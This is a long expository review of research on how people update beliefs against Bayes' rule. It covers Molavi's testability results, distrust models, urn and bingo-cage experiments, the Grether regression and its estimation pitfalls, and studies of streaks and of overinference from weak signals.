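The four respondents had normally distributed beliefs and a simple view of noise. Without such assumptions, almost any behaviour is compatible with Bayes' rule. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) considers a researcher with nearly ideal data. A large group of people start from the same prior, receive independent signals and interpret them in the same way. The researcher observes all their beliefs without error, but not how likely they thought each signal was. Molavi proves that every possible distribution of posteriors is consistent with Bayesian updating if there are finitely many hypotheses and the prior gives each some probability.

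In his example, everyone starts with a 50% belief in a hypothesis. A quarter of the group then moves to 80%, and the rest become certain that it is true. It looks impossible for a group of Bayesians all to move in the same direction, since a Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior. But each person may have expected something like this beforehand:

| Signal | Probability she gave it | Belief after it |
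| --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging news | 31.25% | 80% |
| Proof that the hypothesis is true | 25% | 100% |
| Proof that the hypothesis is false | 43.75% | 0% |

These beliefs average to 50%, as Bayes' rule requires. Nobody received the proof of falsehood, so the researcher sees only increases in belief. The group's model of the world was badly wrong about which signals to expect, but they updated correctly given that model.

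Bayesian updating still places some restrictions on reported beliefs. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never give it more. When a quantity can take infinitely many values, Molavi's condition in *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025) is that the average posterior probability of any event must not exceed its prior probability times some constant, which is the same for all events. Molavi notes that on an unbounded range this excludes posteriors with heavier tails than the prior, meaning posteriors that make extreme values relatively more probable. Strong base-rate neglect can produce such posteriors. With prior and noise variances of 4, a Grether updater with χ0 = 0.5 and χ1 = 0.25 has a posterior variance of 5.3, which is larger than the prior variance. If a whole group with this prior read the same figure and ended with this posterior, their updating could not be Bayesian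 under any theory of how the figure arose.

This restriction is hard to apply in surveys, because they sort inflation into a small number of ranges. The result for finitely many hypotheses then applies, so if a respondent first gives every range some probability, any later answer is consistent with Bayes' rule. If she first puts 0% on the range from 8% to 12% and later puts 10% on it, her answers contradict Bayes' rule, but she may have rounded a small probability down to zero.

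Bayes' rule becomes testable again under stronger assumptions about what people expect. If people know the true probabilities of the signals, their average posterior must equal their prior. In Molavi's example the prior is 50% and the average posterior is 95%, so the group would fail this test. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv proposed a weaker assumption in 2016, under which people may have the probabilities wrong but must know which signals are possible. With two hypotheses, the prior must then lie between the lowest and highest posteriors. The group fails this test too, because its posteriors range from 80% to 100%.

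Researchers cannot use the condition on averages in an information-provision experiment that shows everybody the same inflation rate, because the average has to cover all the figures that respondents might have seen, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers could instead ask respondents beforehand how they would react to different figures. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser have worked out when such forecasts are jointly consistent with people's later beliefs. In Molavi's example, both observed posteriors are above 50%, so every person would have had to predict some chance of her belief falling below 50%, which a researcher can check.

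### Distrust as an explanation

If a suitable belief about signals can excuse almost any behaviour, the excuse explains little. Noor and Yang therefore allow only one reason for departing from the stated probabilities, incomplete trust. The person applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of what she has been told, with weight t, and an alternative theory of how the signal arises:

perceived likelihood = t × stated likelihood + (1 − t) × likelihood under the alternative

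The model is testable because t and the alternative must stay the same across a range of stated likelihoods. Noor and Yang justify this requirement with a bookmaker argument. If someone changed t or the alternative from one announcement to the next, she might swap one bet for another before learning which of two sources she faced, then pay to swap back after learning, whichever source it was.

The household with a 20% prior and an indicator of 80% accuracy might give equal weight to the stated accuracy and to the possibility that the indicator is no better than a coin toss. It would then move to 32% after a warning and 12% after an all-clear, compared with 50% and 6% if it fully trusted the stated accuracy. Both answers lie between the prior and the Bayesian posterior under the stated accuracy, as they would for a conservative household. But the implied weight on the prior is 61% after the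 warning and 42% after the all-clear, because the household learns about the indicator as well as the economy. It considers a recession unlikely, so under the stated accuracy it expects a warning only 32% of the time, compared with 50% if the indicator is a coin toss. A warning therefore makes it more plausible that the indicator is a coin toss, and an all-clear makes it less so.

The household's average posterior is 18%, below its prior of 20%. In a group of such households, those that already thought a recession unlikely would on average come to think it even less likely, while those that thought it likely would come to think it more so. Noor and Yang call this confirmatory updating. It arises even though all the households distrust the indicator equally and have the same alternative theory.

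Suppose instead that the household sees a 50% chance that the agency behind the indicator always issues an all-clear, whatever the economy is doing. It then believes a warning completely and moves to 50%, since such an agency would never issue one. It discounts an all-clear and moves only to 14%. A researcher who assumed that the household fully trusted the agency might conclude that the household is prone to pessimism.

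When respondents distrust a source, their revisions may not be proportional to their perception gaps, even if they follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a Bayesian respondent has a normal prior with mean 4% and variance 4, and reads an inflation figure. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the figure is accurate with a noise variance of 4, and a 50% chance that it is an arbitrary number between −6% and 14%. She lowers her forecast by 0.7 points if the figure is 2%, by 1.0 if it is 0%, and by only 0.7 if it is −2%, because her trust in the source rises to 69% after a figure of 2% but falls to 23% after a figure of −2%. The normal learning formula would predict a revision three times as large for −2% as for 2%.

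### Why distrust explains underreaction better than overreaction

Noor and Yang say that a person underreacts to surprises if, of two signals with the same likelihood ratio, the one that is rarer under every hypothesis leaves her closer to her prior. They prove that a person who lacks full trust does this for every stated source exactly when her alternative theory is uninformative, as with the coin toss. Such a person also revises too little after every signal. In Saeed's 2026 experiment, participants updated less on average when the signal was rarer, which suggests underreaction to surprises.

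If a person overreacted to surprises, the rarer signal would move her further from her prior. This requires the alternative theory of the source to favour the same hypotheses as the stated one, but more strongly. For example, she might suspect that an indicator with a stated accuracy of 80% is always right. A household with a 20% prior that puts half the weight on that theory moves to 69% after a warning and 3% after an all-clear, so it overreacts to both.

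A single theory of this kind cannot work for every source. The theory that red lights always precede recessions strengthens the inference from a source whose red light means that a recession is likely, but weakens the inference from a source whose red light means that a recession is unlikely. An uninformative alternative pulls beliefs back to the prior whatever the source. Noor and Yang prove that in their general setting, which has at least four possible states, no alternative produces overreaction to surprises for every stated source.

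The result has an exception when there are only two hypotheses and the signal always favours the same one, as in many laboratory tasks. Then a perfectly accurate alternative does produce overreaction throughout. Overreaction in such a task therefore does not prove that the participant's updating rule is non-Bayesian. But a Bayesian explanation would require the participant to believe that the experimenter had understated the quality of the evidence, and it is easier to imagine participants suspecting that the experimenter had overstated it.

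### What a test of the rule requires

Researchers can test the rule by giving people known likelihoods. Urn experiments come closest to this, and some ask for a whole distribution to measure participants' uncertainty as well. But participants may not believe the probabilities they are told. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the description of how the signals arose.

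Researchers can also measure trust or confidence separately. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* measured confidence with bets. Participants looked at a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds, and stated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white. They earned $3 if they were within three percentage points of the correct answer. They then chose between keeping the bet on their own answer and taking a lottery with the same prize. A participant who preferred the lottery only when its chance of winning exceeded 70% was, by her own estimate, 70% sure that her answer was close enough. Finally, participants saw the result of a test of the square's colour, with a known accuracy of 60% or 80%, and updated their beliefs.

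When participants had longer to look, they were more confident in their priors and put less weight on the test. Under Bayes' rule, this extra confidence should not change the weight on the test. Someone who is sure that 50 squares are white should move to 80% after a positive test with 80% accuracy. So should someone who thinks that 40 or 60 squares are white with equal probability. A positive result takes her to 73% if the number is 40 and to 86% if it is 60, but it also makes 60 more likely, so the average is again 80%. Without the separate measure of confidence, researchers might have attributed the smaller revisions to distrust of the test. All participants did the quarter-second tasks first, so practice may account for part of the difference.

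The same bets could measure confidence in any probability that the researcher can verify, such as how often a forecaster has been right. When a survey respondent hardly revises her forecast, underinference is a much more likely explanation if she has said that the source is accurate and bet money on it.

Other tests rely on predictions that hold whatever likelihoods people have in mind. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tests two of them in an experiment with several periods. Order independence means the same signals should lead to the same final belief, whatever order they arrive in. Prior sufficiency means a person's latest posterior should contain everything relevant from past signals, so two people with the same posterior should react alike to the same new signal, even if they reached that posterior in different ways.

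With two indicators of 80% accuracy and a prior of 50%, a Bayesian who sees a warning and then an all-clear returns to 50%. A person with χ0 = 0.5 ends at 33%, or at 67% if the all-clear comes first. A conservative person with τ = 0.4 ends at 48% in the first order and 52% in the second, which is a small violation. Someone who underinfers but uses her prior correctly ends at 50% in both orders and passes the test. No test that leaves the likelihoods free can detect her error, because a Bayesian who thought the indicators less accurate would report the same beliefs.

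A Bayesian who is learning how reliable a source is can also violate prior sufficiency as the experimenter measures it. Her reaction to the source's next signal may depend on whether its earlier signals were consistent, even if her belief about the economy is the same in both cases. The violation appears because the experimenter recorded her belief about the economy but not her belief about the source. For repeated forecasts, researchers use tests that compare how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. These tests do not require a specified likelihood for each signal, but they assume that people are right on average about the signals they will receive.

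## Urn experiments and the Grether regression

In an urn experiment, the experimenter tells participants all the relevant probabilities, so every question has one correct answer. Psychologists ran dozens of these experiments between 1964 and 1973, many of them with bags of poker chips, and economists began using the method in 1980. Participants' answers are the main evidence on the size of the two exponents in the Grether model.

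### Edwards's poker chips

Ward Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips pioneered the method. In 1968 Edwards illustrated it with this problem. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 70% blue and 30% red. Somebody chooses an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red urn? According to Benjamin's (2018) review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, Edwards reported that most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70% or 80%.

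The correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Four of the red chips therefore cancel the four blue ones, and the other four give odds of (7/3)^4, or 29.6 to 1.

The two urns are equally likely beforehand, so the prior log-odds are zero and the prior exponent has no effect. The likelihood exponent is then the log of the reported odds divided by the log of the Bayesian odds. For an answer of 75%, this gives

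χ1 = log 3 / log 29.6 = 1.10 / 3.39 = 0.32

An answer of 80% implies an exponent of 0.41, and an answer of 70% implies 0.25. Someone who answers 70% after seeing twelve chips is only as confident as a Bayesian who has seen one red chip.

One reason may be that people respond to the wrong feature of the sample. In a symmetric task like this, only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips matters, so two red chips out of two are as informative as 51 out of 100. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that people go by the proportion instead. In 1972 they described two decks of cards, one with two thirds marked "a" and the other with one third. Separate groups of participants considered samples of different sizes, each with two thirds a's.

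| Sample | Correct answer | Median answer | Implied χ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 a's, 2 others | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 a's, 4 others | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 a's, 20 others | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The median answer hardly changed as the evidence became overwhelming, so the implied exponent fell by a factor of nine. The likelihood exponent therefore describes how people answer a particular problem, and researchers cannot assume it will be the same for another problem.

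Other experiments found less extreme results. Benjamin pooled data from many of them to estimate separate effects of sample size and sample proportion. If a sample doubles in size and keeps the same proportion, a Bayesian's log-odds double, but the participants' log-odds rose by only about a third. They came closer to the correct response when only the proportion changed.

### Grether's bingo cages

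The early psychology experiments are little known among economists. David Grether told Benjamin that drafts of his 1980 paper had cited them, but he recalled a referee asking him to remove the references. Later economists built on Grether's experiments instead.

The psychologists' claim that people ignore prior probabilities rested largely on hypothetical stories. Participants could fill in the missing details however they liked and gained nothing by being accurate. Grether therefore used physical random devices and offered some participants money for correct answers.

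*Are People Bayesian?* (El-Gamal and Grether, 1995) analyses 4,520 choices by 257 students at four colleges in and around Los Angeles. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, while cage B held three of each. The experimenter announced the prior chance of cage A, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, then spun a third cage to choose between them without showing participants the result. Participants saw six draws with replacement from the chosen cage and said which cage they thought it was. One room of participants received a flat fee. In the other room, the experimenter picked one task at random at the end and paid $10 to everyone who had answered it correctly. Participants also elected a monitor to inspect the equipment and watch the draws, which gave them some reason to trust the stated probabilities.

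A sample of four N's and two G's matches the contents of cage A exactly, and a sample of three N's and three G's matches cage B. People who use Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic judge how probable a source is by how closely the sample resembles it, so they choose A after four N's whatever the prior. However, if the prior chance of A is 1/3, its posterior probability after four N's is only 41%, so B is the better choice.

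The students clearly used the prior to some extent. After four N's, they chose cage A 38% of the time when its prior was 1/3, 79% when it was 1/2, and 90% when it was 2/3. But 38% is a large minority, given that B was the more likely cage when A's prior was 1/3.

El-Gamal and Grether then asked which rule each student was following. They considered rules that set a minimum number of N's for choosing A under each prior, and allowed students to make some of their choices at random. They assigned each student to the rule that fitted best and penalised the addition of further rules. With three rules, the procedure selected these:

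| Rule | N's needed, prior 1/3 | N's needed, prior 1/2 | N's needed, prior 2/3 | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 5 | 4 | 3 | 120 |
| Ignoring the prior | 4 | 4 | 4 | 93 |
| Overusing the prior | 6 | 4 | 2 | 44 |

With their penalty, the procedure selected two rules and classified 162 students as following Bayes' rule and 95 as ignoring the prior. Bayes' rule was therefore the most common rule in the pooled sample. The individual classifications are less reliable, since in the paper's simulations the procedure misclassified about 15% of participants who followed Bayes' rule but made random errors.

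This need not contradict Edwards, whose participants were far from Bayesian, because a choice between two cages is a much weaker test than a stated probability. The choice shows only which cage the participant thinks is more likely. Multiplying both Grether exponents by the same positive number never changes that, so a person whose exponents are both 0.3 makes exactly the same choices as a Bayesian. The choices also place the ratio of the exponents only within a wide range, because a sample of six balls has few possible outcomes. Anyone whose prior exponent is between 0.51 and 1.49 times her likelihood exponent follows the "Bayes' rule" row of the table. A ratio below 0.49 leads to the second row, and one between 1.51 and 2.49 leads to the third. Most of the students could therefore have underinferred as badly as Edwards's participants, and El-Gamal and Grether could not have detected it.

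### Payment and experience

In the 1980 paper, Grether found that inexperienced participants and those without a financial motive ignored the prior, as the psychologists had predicted. For the others, the evidence was less clear.

The later data suggest that payment makes people less likely to ignore the prior and less likely to choose at random. When El-Gamal and Grether allowed for two decision rules, they classed 42% of the flat-fee students as ignoring the prior, compared with 32% of those who could win the bonus. They estimated that the flat-fee students chose at random in 35% of tasks, compared with 26% for the bonus group. *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic* (Grether, 1992) reports further experiments with bingo cages, in which nonsensical or incoherent answers were three times as common without financial incentives. Most participants in both groups still behaved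 reasonably.

Random answers depend on neither the prior nor the evidence, so careless participants make a group appear to neglect both. Part of the apparent neglect among unpaid participants may therefore be lack of effort, and inexperienced participants may likewise improve with practice. In 1992 Grether advised treating data from unpaid experiments as possibly contaminated and using statistical methods that a few absurd answers cannot distort.

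In the same experiments, participants also seemed to use different strategies in mathematically equivalent problems, depending on which sample they happened to see. He called this result unsettling, and it is another reason to doubt that a person has one fixed pair of exponents.

### The regression and its coefficients

If participants state probabilities, a researcher can estimate both exponents at once. Taking logarithms of the Grether model and adding a constant and an error term gives an ordinary linear regression:

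log reported odds = constant + χ1 × log likelihood ratio + χ0 × log prior odds + error

Each question a participant answers supplies one data point. The experimenter knows the likelihood ratio and the prior odds, and the participant's answer gives the posterior odds on the left side of the equation.

Under Bayesian updating both coefficients equal one, but statistical software normally tests whether a coefficient differs from zero. A χ1 of 0.6 that differs significantly from zero shows that participants responded to the evidence, but also that they underinferred. Likewise, a χ0 of 0.6 shows that participants used the base rate but gave it too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. The constant should be zero, and a positive constant means that participants lean toward the first hypothesis regardless of the evidence.

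The experimenter has to vary the prior and the evidence separately. If the urns are always equally likely, the last term is always zero and χ0 cannot be estimated. If strong evidence always comes with a high prior, the regression cannot separate their effects on the answer.

Grether also tried a version with an extra term for samples that exactly match the contents of one of the cages. This term measures whether resemblance has an effect beyond what the likelihood ratio captures. When participants only choose a cage, researchers can estimate a similar equation for the probability of choosing A, but the size of the coefficients depends on how noisy the choices are, so only their ratio is informative about updating.

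### The pooled estimates

Benjamin's review combines 16 papers that used two symmetric urns and reported enough detail to calculate the correct answers. He isolated the likelihood exponent by considering problems in which the urns were equally likely.

| Problems | Estimate of χ1 | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sample sizes | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| All sample sizes, participants paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.028 |
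| A single draw | 0.70 | 0.057 |
| A single draw, participants paid for accuracy | 0.86 | 0.078 |

Underinference is by far the more common error, and it persists when participants have money at stake. An exponent of 0.38 would give 78% as the answer to Edwards's problem, within the range he reported.

The first two rows are slopes of a line through all the problems. Problems with overwhelming evidence influence such a line most, and people underinfer most in those problems, so 0.20 exaggerates the typical error. The last two rows are simple averages over the problems with one draw, of which there were only 16, seven of them with payment. People are fairly close to Bayes' rule when they see one draw and have a financial incentive. For samples of two to six draws, the averages range from 0.52 to 1.06 without a clear pattern.

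The pattern changes somewhat when the signal is a number drawn from a normal distribution. In those experiments, participants underinferred if the number was far from what either hypothesis predicted. Otherwise they were nearly Bayesian or overinferred.

Benjamin also concludes that people generally give too little weight to their priors, and that a prior exponent above one is rare. He points out that this base-rate neglect is compatible with underinference, because both exponents can be below one at the same time. Economists sometimes see a conflict because base-rate neglect sounds like overreaction to news. Underinference accounts for the whole error when the hypotheses start out equally likely, and base-rate neglect does when the signal is uninformative.

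Between these extremes, the balance depends on the problem. When a signal supports what a person already believes, both errors leave her less confident than she should be. When it contradicts her prior, they pull in opposite directions. She then overreacts if

(1 − χ0) × size of prior log-odds > (1 − χ1) × size of log likelihood ratio

Suppose her exponents are χ1 = 0.7 and χ0 = 0.6, and she receives a warning that is 80% accurate. If she starts at 50%, she moves to 73% when she should move to 80%. If she starts at 5%, she moves to 31% when she should move to 17%. She overreacts to the warning whenever her prior is below 26%. This may partly explain why people seem to jump to conclusions in daily life yet underinfer in laboratories, where the two urns are often equally likely.

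### Certain answers, noisy priors and misleading averages

One of the regression's several statistical problems is that the log-odds are infinite when participants answer 0% or 100%. Researchers can drop these answers or replace them with slightly less extreme ones, and the estimates depend on which they choose. Suppose a participant answers 100% when the likelihood ratio is 4 and the correct answer is 80%. Replacing 100% with 99% implies a likelihood exponent of 3.3, while replacing it with 99.9% implies 5.0. Dropping the answer removes one of the clearest cases of overreaction from the data. Careful researchers report results for more than one of these methods, or use medians, which depend less on the replacement value.

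A second problem affects studies that ask participants for their priors. People report their beliefs with some error, and error in an explanatory variable biases its coefficient toward zero. If the prior and the evidence are uncorrelated, the regression gives on average

estimated χ0 = true χ0 × V / (V + U)

where V is the variance of the true prior log-odds and U is the variance of the reporting error. Suppose half the participants have a prior of 20% and half have a prior of 80%, so that V is 1.9. Suppose also that the reporting error has a standard deviation of 1, which is enough to turn a true 50% into a reported 73%. The estimated exponent is then 0.66, even if every participant is a perfect Bayesian. The researcher would mistake careless reporting for base-rate neglect.

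Measurement error in the prior can also bias χ1, the coefficient on the evidence. If the prior comes from a first sample and the new evidence from a second sample from the same urn, the two tend to be positively correlated. The coefficient on the evidence then picks up part of the prior's effect. This pushes χ1 up, so the same noise can also look like overinference.

Grether's design avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the prior with a cage of numbered balls. In a survey about inflation, researchers cannot assign the prior, but they can ask for it twice, in different ways. The errors in the two answers are at least partly independent, so researchers can use one answer to correct for the error in the other.

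Average answers can also misrepresent how individuals update. Suppose two thirds of participants give the correct 97% to Edwards's problem and the rest don't understand it and say 50%. The average answer is 81%, which implies a likelihood exponent of 0.43, although no participant has that exponent. The median is 97%, so a researcher who looked at medians would conclude that the group is Bayesian, even though a third of it isn't. Many of the papers in Benjamin's pooled data report only mean or median answers.

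Participants' errors can also cancel, so that a group follows Bayes' rule on average even though its members do not. *Belief updating* describes an experiment on financial decisions in which participants were close to Bayes' rule on average but differed substantially from one another. For example, if half of a group has a likelihood exponent of 0.5 and the other half has 1.5, the average is 1, which matches Bayes' rule.

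### Missed and misread signals

A low likelihood exponent means that a person responds weakly to evidence, but it does not identify the reason. She may notice every signal and give each one too little weight, or she may behave as if some had never appeared. She may also misread a signal that contradicts her view as supporting it. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled this last error in 1999 as a form of confirmation bias.

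Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *How much do we learn?*, use a single model to estimate from participants' choices how often they miss signals and how often they misread them. Participants acted as if they missed 28% of all signals, and they misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors.

An earlier version, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2017), in *Signal perception and belief updating*, sets out the mathematics. Let p be the chance of missing a signal and q the chance of misreading a contradicting signal that she has not missed. If she already leans toward yellow and sees a yellow and b brown results, she perceives on average

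yellow results = (1 − p) × (a + q × b)

brown results = (1 − p) × (1 − q) × b

Under the 2025 estimates, she treats three yellow and three brown results as about 2.6 yellow and 1.7 brown. Suppose her prior is equivalent to six yellow and four brown results, so she expects 60% yellow. After three of each, a Bayesian would lower this estimate to 56%. She stays at 60% because she reads the balanced evidence as support for what she already thought.

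The paper calls the tendency to miss signals conservatism, but in Grether's terms it is underinference. Missing 28% of signals has the same average effect on log-odds as a likelihood exponent of 0.72. Misreading makes the exponent depend on the direction of the signal. In a task with two symmetric urns, the average exponent would be 0.72 for a confirming signal and 0.45 for a contradicting one. A Grether regression with a single χ1 would produce a value between the two that depends on the share of contradicting signals in the experiment.

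The 2017 version describes an experiment with 157 students in Rotterdam. A large wheel was part yellow and part brown, in proportions that the students placing bets did not know. They bet on the proportions, heard the results of three spins, and bet again, repeating this until they had heard nine results. The researchers inferred beliefs from the bets in two ways. First, they asked students to choose between a bet on the wheel and a bet on a playing card with known odds. Second, they asked students to choose between two bets on the wheel. The second method matters because many people dislike betting on unknown odds, which a researcher comparing the wheel with the card can mistake for a belief. The estimated share of missed signals was 13 percentage points lower with the second method.

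That version estimated that people missed 65% of signals and misread 17%. The published version has a similar estimate for misread signals, but its estimate for missed signals is less than half as large. It is safer to conclude that people miss some signals than to rely on a particular percentage.

### Reactions to streaks

Every model so far omits something, and a bias omitted from a regression can show up as a different bias that the regression includes. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) examines how often this happens. In its experiment at Maastricht University, 88 participants each completed 30 tasks.

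In every task, the computer chose one of 99 urns at random. The first urn held 1 red ball and 99 blue ones, the second held 2 red balls, and so on up to 99. Participants saw one, two or three draws from the urn, with replacement, and reported their beliefs about the percentage of red balls in it. They then saw three, five or seven more draws from the same urn and reported again. In half of the tasks they also received one cent for each red ball in the urn, so they had a reason to hope it held many. Accurate reports raised their expected earnings, and the average payment was 15.90 euros.

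Participants reported a whole distribution by moving two sliders, one for the percentage they expected and one for their uncertainty about it. The sliders controlled a beta distribution, a family of curves for unknown proportions with two parameters, a and b. When all proportions are equally likely, both parameters equal 1. A Bayesian then adds 1 to a for every red ball she sees and 1 to b for every blue ball. Raising the likelihood and the prior to powers, as in the Grether model, gives

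new a − 1 = χ1 × red balls + χ0 × (old a − 1)

new b − 1 = χ1 × blue balls + χ0 × (old b − 1)

Each task therefore provides two equations, whereas a single stated probability would provide one. Suppose a participant sees two red balls, reports the correct distribution, and then sees two more red balls and three blue ones.

| Rule | New a and b | Expected share of red | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
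| Bayes' rule | 5 and 4 | 56% | 15.7 points |
| Overinference, χ1 = 2 | 7 and 7 | 50% | 12.9 points |
| Base-rate neglect, χ0 = 0.5 | 4 and 4 | 50% | 16.7 points |

Overinference and base-rate neglect lead to the same expected share here, and only the reported uncertainty distinguishes them.

Gonzalez-Fernandez first estimated a baseline model with these two biases, separately for each participant. He then added confirmation bias, reactions to the bonus for red balls, and reactions to streaks. A streak occurs when the last three balls of the second sample have the same colour. The order of the balls carries no information because the draws are independent. Participants who give balls of that colour extra weight after a streak show what he calls the hot-hand fallacy, and those who give them less weight show what he calls the gambler's fallacy.

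In the full model, about 65% of participants showed the hot-hand fallacy, 31% base-rate neglect and 27% overinference. Confirmation bias was rare. A participant could have several biases at once.

Gonzalez-Fernandez compared models with all eight combinations of the three additional kinds of bias and counted how often a finding disappeared when he added one more kind. Findings of overinference disappeared in 32.5% of these comparisons, findings of the hot-hand fallacy in 7.2%, and findings of base-rate neglect in 1.9%. Adding streaks made the most difference to overinference, with 75 of 143 findings disappearing across the four comparisons that added them. Each finding is for one participant in one model, so the same person can be counted up to four times.

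Suppose a participant gives each red ball the correct weight of one in most samples, but a weight of two when the sample ends in three reds. A model that ignores streaks has to fit a single weight to all red balls, and the best-fitting weight is above one. Samples that end in three reds also tend to contain many red balls, so they strongly influence the estimate. Once the model allows a separate weight after streaks, the ordinary weight returns to about one and the finding of general overinference disappears.

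She still departs from Bayes' rule by overreacting, but only after streaks, so a researcher who knows this can predict which samples will mislead her.

It is less certain that participants react to the order of the balls. In a three-ball sample, a streak means that all three balls have the same colour, and longer samples that end in a streak also tend to be mostly one colour. Kahneman and Tversky's participants responded strongly to the proportion of colours in a sample, and people who do that would react most to the samples that Gonzalez-Fernandez classes as streaks. Showing participants the same balls in a different order would help separate the two explanations.

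The number of statistical tests also inflates the count of participants who appear biased. The full model involves twelve tests for each participant, so a perfect Bayesian would have about a 46% chance of failing at least one at the usual 5% level if the tests were independent. The number of participants with no significant bias was 15 in the baseline model and only one in the full model. With a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, these figures rise to 31 and 17. The main pattern still holds, since 70% of the findings of overinference disappeared when streaks were added, with the same strict threshold in every model.

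The apparent robustness of base-rate neglect calls for more caution, because the prior in these regressions is the participant's own first report. Any error in that report would lower the estimated prior exponent in all eight models, so they would all show base-rate neglect even if participants gave their priors full weight. Gonzalez-Fernandez checked for this by adding artificial noise to the reported uncertainty and found similar results. But he averaged 200 noisy versions of each report before re-estimating the models, which cancels most of the added noise. The check also cannot remove the original error.

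The pooled estimates are much less informative than the individual ones. In the pooled baseline model, the estimated weight is 37 on a red ball and 76 on a blue ball, when both should be 1, and the model explains less than 1% of the variation in the reports. Very narrow reported distributions are probably responsible, because a few of them can dominate the estimates. A participant who reports 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point has chosen values of about 1,250 each for a and b, whereas a Bayesian's two parameters add up to at most 12 after ten balls. Overinference is no longer significant in the pooled full model, but the weight on a red ball there has a standard error of 42, so the result is almost no evidence about whether people overinfer. When estimated separately for each person, the full model explains about two thirds of the variation.

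Gonzalez-Fernandez also converted the data into the traditional form by calculating the probability, under each reported distribution, that the urn was at least half red. The Grether regression then gives a prior exponent of 0.68 and a likelihood exponent of 2.2. The prior exponent indicates base-rate neglect, which agrees with Benjamin's review, but the likelihood exponent is above one, while in the review it is below one.

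The conversion may account for some of this difference. A participant who expects 60% red with a standard deviation of 15 points gives a probability of about 75% to a mostly red urn. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that probability rises to about 98%. Participants who are too sure of their estimates therefore appear to overinfer, even if their expected percentages are right. Many tasks in this experiment also provided only weak evidence, and other experiments have found that people tend to overinfer from weak signals.

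## Experiments on why people react too little or too much

Underinference is the standard finding in urn experiments, but almost all the evidence for it comes from fairly strong signals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) looked at the 21 papers in Benjamin's review that use symmetric signals with two possible values. None tested a single signal with accuracy below 60%. Much everyday news is weaker than that. One opinion poll or one day's share prices may hardly change the odds of an event several months away.

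### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues assume that people often know which way news should move their beliefs, but not how far. For example, praise from a manager makes a promotion more likely, but it is hard to say by how much. In their model, a person makes a rough guess at a signal's strength, meaning the size of its log likelihood ratio. She knows the guess is rough, so she shifts it toward the strength of a typical signal. As a result, she overrates weak signals and underrates strong ones on average.

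If the strengths and the errors in her guesses both follow log-normal distributions (distributions whose logarithms are normal), the average result is

perceived strength = k × strength^β

The power β works like the learning rate in the normal learning formula. It is the variance of log signal strength divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the person's errors in judging log strength. It equals 1 for someone who judges strength perfectly and approaches 0 for someone who knows only the signal's direction. Dividing the perceived strength, k × strength^β, by the true strength gives the implied likelihood exponent, k × strength^(β − 1), which falls as signals become stronger when β is below 1.

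The researchers tested this in 2021 with 500 people recruited online. Each participant saw the make-up of two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. The computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant stated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the accuracy of a card from 50.5% to 95% by changing the mix of suits. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to work out. Accurate answers raised a participant's chance of a $100 bonus.

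Nearly everyone revised in the right direction. The estimates were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which imply the following responses from a prior of 50%:

| Accuracy of the card | Weight on the signal (implied χ1) | Resulting belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 1.90 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 60% | 1.09 | 61% |
| 64% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 70% | 0.92 | 68% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 76% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

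People switch from overinference to underinference when a signal's accuracy reaches about 64%. The turning point is less sharp in the raw answers. In an earlier version of the paper (March 2023), Augenblick and colleagues found clear overinference below 60% and clear underinference from 67% up, but no clear error in between.

Overreacting to one weak signal causes only a small error. Someone who gives a 51% signal nearly twice its proper weight is wrong by about one percentage point. But the errors add up over many weak signals. After ten such signals in the same direction, a Bayesian who started at 50% is at 60%, while a person who gives each signal a weight of 1.9 is at 68%. People may also pay too much for weak evidence, since participants who could buy signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

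A Grether model with a fixed χ1 cannot fit these results. Conservatism does better in one respect, because the exponent it implies also falls as signals become stronger, but that exponent never rises above one. An anchored rule comes close if the anchor is a moderately confident belief instead of the prior. With τ = 0.25 and an anchor of 64% in the direction of the signal, the rule stays within one percentage point of the fitted curve for the accuracies in the table from 55% to 95%. It overshoots for the weakest signals, giving 54% after a 51% signal, where the fitted curve gives 52%.

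It is less certain that the cause is a mental adjustment toward a typical signal strength. Participants might know the direction of a signal but make random errors about its strength. After a 51% signal, an answer on the correct side of 50% can be too low by at most one point but too high by as much as 49. After a 95% signal, it can be too low by as much as 45 points but too high by at most five. Random errors could therefore make average answers too high after weak signals and too low after strong ones, as the model predicts.

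Augenblick and colleagues compared participants rather than manipulating how precisely they judged strength. The pattern was stronger among participants whose weights varied more from question to question and among those who scored worse on a short test of reflective thinking. It was also stronger in the early rounds. Imprecise judgment would explain all of these results, but so would careless answering.

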